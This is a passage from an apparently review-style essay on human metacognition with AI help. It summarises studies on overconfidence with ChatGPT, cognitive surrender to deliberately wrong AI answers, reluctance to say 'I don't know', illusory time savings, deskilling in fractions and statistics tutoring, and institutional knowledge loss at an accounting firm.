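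The findings about confidence are also mixed. Speed is the clearest reason to expect AI to mislead people at least as much as search does. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, studied search features that show an answer directly on the results page, such as Google's knowledge panels, and found that easier retrieval made people more confident in their own knowledge. A chatbot that answers in two seconds makes retrieval even easier. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that spends ten minutes on a research question should be less misleading, because its user has even longer than Ward's 25 seconds to notice that she doesn't know the answer.

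If Eliseev and Marsh are right about the previews, however, a chatbot should inflate confidence less than a search engine does, because its users get the answer without seeing a list of hits. A chat also looks like a conversation with somebody else, which might help people remember that the answer was not theirs. But participants in *The AI Memory Gap* had trouble saying a week later which ideas had come from the chatbot.

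In Melumad and Yun's experiments, which compared search and AI directly, the AI users thought they had learned less than the searchers did. This counts against a simple extrapolation from search to AI. But participants were rating what they had learned about the topic they had just read about, such as gardening or health, and people can feel they learned little about gardening while still feeling cleverer in general. Fisher, Goddu and Keil's procedure would measure that general feeling if it included an extra group who put the questions about zips and the moon to a chatbot and then rated themselves on the same unrelated topics. If people rate themselves more highly after searching because the answers come quickly, the chatbot group's ratings should be at least as high as the searchers'. If the list of hits is the cause instead, their ratings should be closer to those of the people who were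 handed the answers.

Search experiments are much less informative about skills, because people who used a search engine still mostly practiced the reasoning that an AI can do for them.

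## Can people tell how well they did with AI's help?

In most experiments on self-judgement with AI, people judged how well they did with its help, not how well they would have done alone. Misjudging this assisted performance doesn't show that someone has lost a skill or failed to notice losing one, because assisted performance is not one of the four numbers needed to measure an unnoticed loss. Such mistakes still matter, because people who do most of their work with AI see little else to judge their ability by.

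### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. One problem presents a short argument about lie detectors and asks which of five statements its author implies. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, appeared beside the problems on the screen. Participants had to send it at least one message per problem but could answer as they liked.

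Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had got right. The average estimate was 16.5 and the average score was 13.0.

The AI did help, since 3,543 people who solved the same problems alone in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.5. GPT-4o by itself averaged 13.7, so the average participant with AI would have done slightly better by submitting its answers unread. Many came close to doing that. About three-quarters of the nearly 12,000 messages were more or less copies of the problems, and 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI.

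These participants had no particular reason to judge themselves carefully, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with 452 people and promised extra pay for accurate estimates. This time they also recruited their own group to work without AI.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
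| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, people overestimated their scores by about four points whether or not they had AI. This result does not support the title of HIIT's press release on the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. AI users in the first experiment looked more overconfident than Jansen's participants, but that comparison is less fair because it is between two separate studies.

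The two groups may still have misjudged their scores for different reasons. After the first experiment, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, about four more than it did. They estimated their own score with its help at about one point lower. Perhaps they overrated the AI and then assumed they had done about as well. That explanation wouldn't apply to the people who worked alone, because they had no AI to overrate.

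Participants also rated their confidence after every answer. With AI, they averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the second experiment, this figure was 62% with AI and 61% without. So AI does not seem to have made people worse at sensing which of their answers were doubtful, though they were poor at it with or without AI.

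### Low scorers, high scorers and AI experts

Among people working alone, the familiar Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared, in which low scorers overestimate themselves the most. Fernandes and colleagues report that it vanished when people used AI. They reached this conclusion with a statistical model in which each person has a skill level θ. The share of problems the person solves is Φ(θ), where Φ is the standard function that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The share they think they have solved is

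Φ((θ + b) / σ).

The term b is a general tendency to guess too high, and σ measures how loosely guesses follow skill. If σ is 1, everyone's guess is their skill plus the same b. If σ is larger, guesses move towards the middle of the scale, so weak solvers guess too high and strong solvers may guess too low.

For Jansen's participants, who had no AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. For the AI users in the first experiment, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. Putting those values into the formula gives these guesses for people at three levels of skill:

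| Expected score out of 20 | Guess without AI | Guess with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 10.0 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16.8 | 15.1 | 18.5 |

The strongest solver in the table underestimates their performance without AI, but everyone overestimates theirs with it. The second experiment gave a similar result for σ, which was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. The value with AI was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

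This doesn't mean that AI gave weak reasoners better insight into themselves, because it pulled most scores into a narrow band around its own, leaving smaller differences in skill for people's guesses to reflect. We also can't tell whether the lowest scorers with AI were the weakest reasoners, because nobody tested them without it. Some may have overruled the AI when it was right. Fernandes and colleagues say that AI may have made people equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they had done.

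Participants who claimed more technical understanding on an AI literacy questionnaire overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so technical understanding accounts for around 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated. Technical understanding had no measurable relation to how many problems they solved. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in HIIT's release that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work effectively with AI.

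A simpler explanation is that participants rated their own AI literacy, and people who rate themselves generously on one questionnaire will probably do so on the next. The result suggests that feeling knowledgeable about AI doesn't protect people from overconfidence, but it gives no reason to think that a course on how language models work would make them overconfident.

### What happens when the models improve

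These experiments used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which got about a third of the problems wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes on problems like these, and that alone should shrink the overestimate.

Suppose a newer model solves 19 of the 20 problems and a participant copies all its answers. She scores 19, so she can't overestimate her score by more than one point. If she guesses 17, as the participants with GPT-4o did, she underestimates it by two. Only the AI's error rate has changed, so she is no better at judging how well she did.

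She might still solve about 10 problems alone, but she can't learn that from a session in which she copied 19 right answers. If the tool seldom fails, she has little occasion to find out, as with the surgeon's AI assistant. People could therefore learn to judge their assisted work almost perfectly while knowing no more than before, or even less, about what they can do without help.

But the overestimate should shrink only if the problems stay the same. People also give better models harder work. The models may err on that work as often as GPT-4o did on logic problems, which would leave as much room for overestimation as before.

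### Following an AI that is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. People who do this stop reasoning about the problem, which distinguishes it from ordinary cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step and continuing to reason about the rest.

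They tested for it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

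In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to it.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, giving right answers | 71.0% |
| AI available, giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

People consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how many people the AI misled, because many of those who followed its bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. The AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to come up with by themselves, and the group without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although that average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

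Access to AI also made people more confident. They rated their overall confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 in the group without AI. Those who had received more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, its users solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, about 5 points more than the other group, while their confidence was 12 points higher.

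That mismatch is bigger than the one Fernandes and colleagues found, probably because of the sabotage. If the AI had been right every time, its users would have solved about 71% of the puzzles, and a confidence of 77 would have been quite close. People seem to have trusted the AI as much as an ordinary chatbot would have deserved on these puzzles, without noticing that this one was less reliable.

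#### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the AI at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong, so hurried people did far better with a correct AI than alone.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They solved 46% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, compared with 31% for the others. But people who had the same payment and feedback and no AI solved 64%. Participants got either both the money and the feedback or neither, so the experiment can't show which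 of them helped.

Participants in this experiment also rated their confidence after each puzzle, before any feedback. They were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right. Still, higher ratings went with somewhat better odds of a correct answer.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test rejected the wrong answers more often, but this did not show up in the second.

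Shaw and Nave could observe only what participants answered, not how hard they had thought. A participant who checks the AI's explanation and finds it convincing gives the same wrong answer as one who simply pastes in the AI's answer. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a more reliable system can be the best choice. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" rather than a complete account of everyday AI use.

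### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The puzzles measured whether people answered correctly, but not whether they knew when not to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

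The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. They wanted wrong answers because if the AI had been right, a person who stopped saying "I don't know" and gave its answer would have been making good use of a tool. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, that can't explain the change.

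In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The next experiment asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. With AI, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Confidence was lower without AI partly because people declined to answer more often, and presumably reported little confidence when they did. But they declined only 17% of the time. Even if they had reported zero confidence each time, their confidence in the remaining answers would have averaged only about 36.

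People who used AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so some of them must have chosen the AI's answer over a correct one they already had or could have reached.

#### What money changed

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined and how often they were right.

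| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment in the series with stored answers, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| With reminders before each question, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown unasked, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
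| The same, with money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI somewhat less often when they had the choice, and they gave more correct answers when AI was available. When the researchers reminded them of the payment before every question, they also declined to answer slightly more often, but still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but the data did not support this.

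The mistake was expensive relative to the experiment's small stakes. Judging from the figures in the first of the three experiments with money, the average AI user lost about 38 cents over six questions, and the average person without AI lost about 8 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question.

#### What the film questions leave open

Outside the laboratory, an AI is usually right about the things people ask it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is mostly correct, and in that case it would often be right to stop. Newer models did better even on these questions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly, though all three failed to identify a character's vehicle in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants were not told that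 the AI was bad at film details, and their trust may have been reasonable given their past experience with chatbots.

Participants were also asked for the colour of a uniform, but never whether they knew it themselves. A person who types in the AI's answer may know that she had no idea before she asked, in which case her confidence of 76 is confidence in the AI. So the drop from 44% to 3% is good evidence that people pass on answers they can't vouch for, but weak evidence that they become unaware of their own ignorance.

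Still, people who rarely have to say "I don't know" lose another chance to notice a gap in their knowledge, much as they do when AI explains things for them.

### How much time AI saves

People also overestimate how much time AI will save on short tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three studies with 2,691 people. The researchers used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them, either alone or with GPT-4o. People expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, and that saving could be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it.

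People underestimated how long they would take with AI, predicting 43 seconds when they needed 86. Their predictions for working alone were much closer: they expected to need 99 seconds and needed 94.

The same team found this pattern in another study, of 1,237 people. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that work with AI took almost a minute longer than people predicted, while their predictions for working alone were off by less than three seconds. The error seems specific to AI, because people expected a highly intelligent human helper to save them much less time. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, and it made the work feel easier even where it saved no time. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake ease for speed, much as readers may think they understand a text because it is easy to read.

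Experience with AI reinforced the error in the third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which had 592 participants. Some had to do two tasks with AI, others did two tasks alone, and then everyone did two easy tasks with AI as an option. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Afterwards, those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer on average.

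The researchers warn of a loop in which people use AI because they think it saves time, and using it strengthens that belief. Their experiment supports the claim that use strengthens the belief, but only within a single session and with a rating scale rather than timing. People who kept using AI also had less chance to find out how fast they were without it. And people may not realise how often they use it. In the first study, one group predicted that they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, while another group that did the tasks used it for 47%.

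People may still make this error on small tasks when models become more capable. In Yu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o took only about three seconds to reply, and participants spent the rest of the time writing the request and dealing with the answer. A person who asks an AI to add two numbers misses a little practice in arithmetic and saves no time.

AI can save hours on long tasks, but neither study tested whether people judge those savings correctly. Both cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers expected early-2025 AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer with them.

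## Can people tell what they could do without AI?

Someone who solves 13 logic problems with ChatGPT may know that she could have solved only 10 alone. Fernandes and colleagues did not ask their participants how many they could have solved alone. To find out whether people know this, researchers have to ask them for P, their estimate of what they can do now without help, and then test them. In some experiments of this kind, people who had received help overestimated what they could do alone, and in others they underestimated it.

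### Help that arrives before anyone asks for it

Outside help was making people overconfident before ChatGPT appeared. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) ran eight experiments with 2,440 people on general knowledge, memory for particular events and problem solving. People judged themselves more accurately when the help was delayed or when they had to choose to receive it.

Both results make sense if people find out what they know by trying. Someone doing a crossword with half the letters filled in never learns which answers she would have got from the clues alone. She has a fair idea if the letters appear only after she has spent a minute on the clues. Having to ask for help also makes her admit that she is stuck. Ward's result with a slowed-down Google fits the same explanation.

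A chatbot answers within seconds, but only when someone types a question. Google's AI summaries appear unasked, as do suggestions from programs that complete people's sentences as they type. These experiments did not test AI, but if the same rule applies to it, people should find it hardest to tell their own contribution from the AI's when they didn't ask for the help.

### High ratings and low marks

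*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four chatbots in an experiment with 85 people, mostly students at European universities. The first was an ordinary chatbot that gave a full answer straight away. The second asked users to explain its answers in their own words. The third offered counterarguments and tempting wrong alternatives, and the fourth gave hints but held back the solution until users had tried.

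Each person used one of the chatbots to learn an academic concept for 6 to 8 minutes and to work on a puzzle about coins and a balance scale for 10 to 15 minutes. After each task, they rated their understanding out of 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 but scored lowest of any group, with 1.90 out of 3 for the concept and 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle. People who had to explain things back rated their understanding slightly lower, at 4.32, but scored higher on the concept, at 2.36.

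The differences in marks for the concept could be due to chance. The clearest result was on the puzzle, where people who got hints beat users of the ordinary chatbot by 1.14 standard deviations. The ratings are also hard to compare with the marks. A student who rates her understanding 4.65 out of 5 is not predicting a mark of 93%, and strict marking can make anyone look overconfident. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence of overconfidence, because users of the ordinary chatbot rated themselves higher than the people who explained things back, although they did no better and probably did worse.

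Nobody in the experiment worked without AI, so it can't show that the ordinary chatbot left its users worse off. They may have learned more than they would have from eight minutes with a textbook. The other three chatbots also gave shorter answers and had buttons for quizzes and summaries, so they differed from the ordinary one in more than the effort they required.

Eleftheriou and colleagues interviewed about one in seven of the participants. One user of the ordinary chatbot said it makes things simpler and faster and that you "don't use that much brain cells". This person knew how little thinking they had done, but could still have believed they understood the material, since people often understand things without much effort.

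### Practising fractions with an assistant

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, asked people for P in almost exactly the form needed. They randomly divided 704 UK adults into five groups. Everyone practised ten fraction problems and saw the correct solution after each one. One group worked alone. Another had a chat assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. The other three had the same assistant plus feedback, a points scheme that rewarded asking for less help, or both.

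The researchers warned everyone who had the assistant that they would later be tested without it. After practising, people predicted how many of six new problems they would solve, then tried to solve them. The predictions in this table were calculated from the published scores and average errors.

| | Right in practice | Predicted on the test, out of 6 | Solved on the test, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
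| Worked alone | 68% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Had the assistant | 77% | 3.2 | 3.7 |

People who worked alone scored 65% on the test and people who had the assistant scored 62%, a difference well within the range of chance. All five groups did better than they expected, and Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far people underestimated themselves.

People with the assistant got 77% of the practice problems right but predicted they would get only about 53% on the test. Ward's Google users seem to have mistaken their assisted score for their own ability, but these people did not. The warning about the test probably helped. They also saw the right solution whenever they made a mistake, and they found the practice about as tiring as people who worked alone did, so it did not feel misleadingly easy. Finally, they had to request any answers they got, which is one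 of the conditions under which Fisher and Oppenheimer found that people judge their own ability more accurately.

People also rated their confidence in each test answer after giving it. When one person's right and wrong answers were compared, the right answer had the higher rating about 75% of the time for people who had worked alone and 70% for those who had the assistant. This difference could also be chance. Both figures are higher than the 62% that Fernandes and colleagues found for logic problems.

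This experiment is a poor test of unawareness because there was hardly any loss to notice. Only 39% of the people with the assistant ever asked it for a full answer, whereas most of the AI group in one of Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments had used AI mainly to get answers. People who asked for more answers did score lower on Maier's test, but they also tended to be less confident about fractions before they started, so they may have been weaker all along. If so, they had some idea of their own ability before they used the assistant.

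The predictions are also consistent with slight unawareness among people who used the assistant. People who worked alone underestimated their scores by 0.93 problems. One group with the assistant underestimated theirs by only 0.53, because they expected slightly higher scores and got slightly lower ones. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, this difference would be just significant at the 5% level if these were the only two groups. There were five groups, so the evidence is weak, though the other three groups with the assistant also underestimated themselves by less than the people who worked alone.

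### Did the feedback tell people anything new?

In two of the groups, people read a short note after each practice problem. A language model wrote the notes from each person's chat record. Each note described how the person had used the assistant, listed the parts of the method they had practised themselves, and pointed out something to notice on the next problem. A bar beside the note ran from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The notes did not include advice to ask for less help or feedback on whether answers were right.

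Without the points scheme, people who had only the assistant asked for the full answer on 18% of the problems, compared with 13% for people who also got notes. With the points scheme, the figures were 15% without notes and 10% with them. The notes raised test scores by about five percentage points, from 62% to 67% without the points scheme and from 58% to 64% with it. The evidence for this improvement is not very strong, because it is statistically significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which Maier and colleagues had chosen in advance.

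People may not have realised how much they were handing over until the notes showed them, and then stopped. The notes taught no mathematics and affected nobody's pay, which fits this explanation. But people also respond to reminders of things they already know. A smoker may cut down after keeping a tally of cigarettes, despite having been aware of smoking before. People were also reminded repeatedly that their use of the assistant was being tracked. Many could have guessed what the researchers were hoping for, although Maier and colleagues had instructed the model not to hint at it.

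The details fit the idea that the notes reminded people of something they already knew at least as well as the idea that people learned it from the notes. With notes, 38% of people asked for at least one full answer, compared with 39% without them. But once people had asked for one answer, they asked for the next one too 56% of the time with notes and 70% of the time without.

Reading the notes did not make people better at predicting their test scores either. This is some evidence against the idea that the notes made people aware of something they hadn't realised, though a person could learn that she had barely practised and still not know how much this would lower her score. Asking people before they read any notes how many full answers they had requested would show whether they already knew.

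### Statistics students who underrated themselves

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) followed engineering undergraduates through a four-week summer course in probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. One group did its practice assignments without AI. Another could use a chatbot however it liked, and a third used the same chatbot after training in how to ask for reasoning and hints. All the students took the quizzes and the final exam without help.

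The students also rated their understanding from 1 to 10. Amanlou and colleagues multiplied each rating by ten and subtracted the student's mark, so a positive number in the last four rows of this table means students overrated themselves.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final exam mark | 56 | 56 | 70 |
| Rating minus mark, topic 2 | −7 | −15 | −7 |
| Rating minus mark, topic 3 | +2 | −5 | −7 |
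| Rating minus mark, topic 4 | +17 | −14 | −1 |
| Rating minus mark, whole course | +8 | −8 | +4 |

Students with unrestricted AI did as well on the exam as students without it, but they rated their understanding of the course about 16 points lower. Perhaps they underrated what they knew because they had so much help learning it.

Students with unrestricted AI rated themselves low as a group, but their ratings were a poor guide to which of them would do well. The correlation between their self-rating for the whole course and their exam mark was only 0.25, compared with 0.75 for students without AI and 0.90 for those with training. If a larger study found the same pattern, it would mean that AI can make people worse at judging their own ability without making them overrate it.

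This result may not hold up, because each group had only about a dozen students. Amanlou and colleagues analysed 37 of the 57 people who began the course. They assigned students to groups by hand, balancing the groups on first-week marks, and later moved four students between the two AI groups based on how they had used the chatbot. A rating multiplied by ten also isn't a predicted mark, though this affects all three groups alike.

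In the fractions experiment, students with unrestricted AI had no measurable loss to notice, and neither did the Middlebury students, who judged AI's effect quite well. In most of the studies where people did learn less, they didn't notice. Bastani's students scored lower than their classmates but thought they had learned as much, and the searchers tested by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo learned less but felt just as sure. Shen and Tamkin's programmers are the main exception, since they scored lower and also said they had learned less. Most of the reassuring evidence therefore comes from cases where AI did little harm, so it is a weak guide to whether people notice when AI does more harm.

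### What people say about their own skills

Surveys can reach people who have used AI for months, which a one-afternoon experiment can't do. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into thinking when they used AI. According to Eleftheriou and colleagues, workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

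Lee and colleagues also asked workers how confident they were that they could do a task without AI, and Maier and colleagues later reused the question. The answer is a rough version of P, but a survey has no test score to compare it with. A worker who says she thinks less about her reports than she used to may be right about that and still not know whether she could write one without AI.

Confidence may also fall as people use AI more. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% of respondents to 96%. The share confident they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% to 86% and then to 73%. For complex problems it fell from 70% to 64%, and for simple ones it began and ended at 100%.

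The samples were so small that the drop from 90% to 73%, or from about 18 people out of 20 to 16 out of 22, could easily be chance. The surveys also didn't reach the same people each time. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the last, and students may have been less confident from the start. Each survey included the same four mathematics problems, and 32% of the first group called the hardest one complex, compared with 61% of the last group. This increase could be because people were losing confidence or because the last group knew less mathematics.

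Even if confidence did fall, the respondents may have noticed a real loss of skill or become less sure of a skill they still had. Their scores on the four problems hardly changed (75% at first and 72% at the end), but they could use ChatGPT, so the scores don't measure what they could do alone.

The largest collection of such self-reports is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025, a version of the company's AI model Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages about their hopes and fears for AI. Other Claude-based programs then sorted the answers. According to AI Native Landscape, 16.3% of those interviewed (about 13,000 people) raised cognitive atrophy, a weakening of the mind through lack of use.

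The interviews began with open questions about what people wanted and didn't want from AI, so they are better evidence than a direct question about lost skills, which could suggest the idea. A good many users evidently think of skill loss without prompting. The others may have thought of it too but mentioned something that worried them more, such as AI's unreliability (27%) or its effect on jobs and the economy (22%). People who agree to an interview with an AI may also not be typical of AI users.

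*Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) reports that students, teachers and academics were especially likely both to say that AI had helped them learn and to worry about atrophy. Tradespeople also often mentioned learning from AI, but hardly any worried about atrophy. Across the survey, people who valued AI for learning were three times more likely to worry about it, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

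People who hand over mental work may have more to lose and be aware of it. But academics also read more articles about how AI affects the mind, and teachers who worry about atrophy may be thinking of their students. Tradespeople may have been calm because they weren't losing any skills, or because nobody had suggested that they might be.

### Fearing a loss and knowing what has gone

A lawyer in Israel told Anthropic about using AI to review contracts and save time, then asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" The lawyer suspects that a skill may be fading, but the suspicion is very general. To know what had been lost, the lawyer would need a more specific observation, such as "I still notice a missing date, but I now overlook clauses that shift liability to my client."

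Knowing that you have lost some skill is different from knowing which one. If L(x) means "I have lost skill x" and K means "I know that", the first is written K∃x L(x) and the second ∃x K L(x). The second implies the first, but the reverse doesn't hold, just as a person who comes home to a broken window may know that a thief has taken something long before she knows what.

The lawyer is not quite in either position, because the lawyer only fears a loss and may be mistaken. Sam Gilbert, who researches cognition at University College London, told Pillay that he doubts AI will cause widespread deskilling. He points out that maps reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but left them able to do it. By the same reasoning, the lawyer may have lost the habit of reading closely but kept the ability. The unnoticed loss would then be negative, because the lawyer would have lost less than they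 feared.

A general fear is also hard to act on. The lawyer could reread every contract in full and lose the time that AI saves, or carry on as before and worry. A lawyer who knew that liability clauses were the problem could reread only those.

Fear of losing skills shows awareness only if it is stronger in people who have lost more. If every lawyer who uses AI says "I'm probably getting rusty", some will be right, but none can tell from that worry alone whether she is one of them. Anthropic interviewed its users but did not test their skills, so nobody knows whether the 13,000 who worried about atrophy had lost more than the rest.

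### Which of the four numbers the studies measured

An unnoticed loss involves four numbers: unaided performance (U), people's estimate of it (P), counterfactual ability (C) and people's estimate of that (Q). The table shows which of these the researchers obtained.

| | U | P | C | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | Yes | As a rating | No | No |
| Maier and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
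| Amanlou and colleagues | Yes | As a rating | Roughly | No |
| Lee and colleagues | No | As a rating | No | No |
| Hümmer and colleagues | No | As a rating | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | No |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the experiments compare P with U, which shows whether people know what they can do now. Some also have a group without AI, so the researchers can estimate C, but only Contractor and Reyes asked the AI users for Q. The fears people described to Anthropic suggest Q is higher than P for some of them, but nobody has measured the difference or tested whether these people are right.

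Researchers can get part of the answer without asking AI users for Q. The unnoticed loss is (P − U) − (Q − C), and researchers can replace the second error, Q − C, with the error of the people who never had AI. In the fractions experiment, this gives −0.53 − (−0.93), an unnoticed loss of 0.4 problems out of six. For the statistics course as a whole, it gives −8 − 8, or −16 points, which would mean that students felt a loss that had not happened.

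The substitution works only if AI users misjudge how well they would have done without AI by as much as people who worked without it misjudge how well they did. There is little reason to expect this. The Middlebury students who had worked without AI greatly overestimated how much it would have helped them, so people can be badly wrong about a way of working they did not try.

The people with Maier's assistant could have made the same predictions and earned the same test scores whether they missed their loss or overestimated it. They predicted that they would solve 3.2 of the six problems, and their real loss was about 0.2. Suppose they thought the assistant had taught them a lot, and that they would have solved only 2.5 if they had never used it. They would then feel that they had gained 0.7, and their unnoticed loss would be 0.9. If they thought instead that the assistant had made them lazy,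 and that they would have solved 3.6 if they had never used it, they would feel a loss of 0.4, twice the real one.

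## Can an institution lose knowledge without noticing?

A hospital can perform heart surgery even though nobody who works there could do every part of it. Some of the knowledge is in people's heads and some is in documents. Some is in routines, such as counting the swabs before closing the wound, which staff can follow without knowing what mistakes led to them. Staff also need to know whom to ask about what. This is like the transactive memory of couples in which one partner remembers the bills and the other remembers the directions.

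A hospital's knowledge can deteriorate while it treats as many patients as ever. A specialist may get out of practice, or a manual may go out of date. Everyone who understood a routine may leave, and the people who still follow it can't tell when to make an exception. Staff who ask an AI their questions stop finding out which colleagues know the answers. Most of the junior developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* had already stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement things.

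Managers can easily miss a loss of knowledge because they mostly measure output. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that AI produces such plausible work that managers think it has replaced the skill behind it. They then hire fewer people and depend more on outside suppliers. The firm gradually loses its tacit knowledge, the undocumented know-how that people pick up by taking part in the work, and discovers the loss when something unusual breaks and nobody understands it well enough to fix it. Rohde based this account on other people's studies and did not test it with new data.

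An organisation can also be partly aware of a loss. Staff may know they no longer understand a system while the managers who decide on training believe the staff still do. For practical purposes, the organisation has noticed the loss only when somebody who can act on it knows about it.

### Seven years of automatic accounting

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that discovered such a loss by accident. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp, is an accounting company in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units keeps the books for other companies, which includes recording how fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars lose value.

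This is complicated because the country's accounting rules and tax rules treat the loss differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts might spread the cost over ten years, at €10,000 a year, while its tax return deducts €25,000 in the first year. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it for years. If she forgets, the error grows and becomes hard to trace.

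Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed. The program took over work that had required judgement and legal knowledge, though it was nothing like a chatbot. The accountants found it completely reliable.

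AccComp tried to preserve the skill. It chose one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others, and the program could show how it had processed the data. But the accountants rarely looked at those explanations, and one of them, Amy (the names are pseudonyms), often tuned out during the internal training. They were legally responsible for the program's reports but sent them to the tax office without examining them. When the tax office asked a question, Mary pasted in the answer the program suggested. Such questions became rare because the reports no longer contained errors, so the accountants had fewer occasions to explain a figure.

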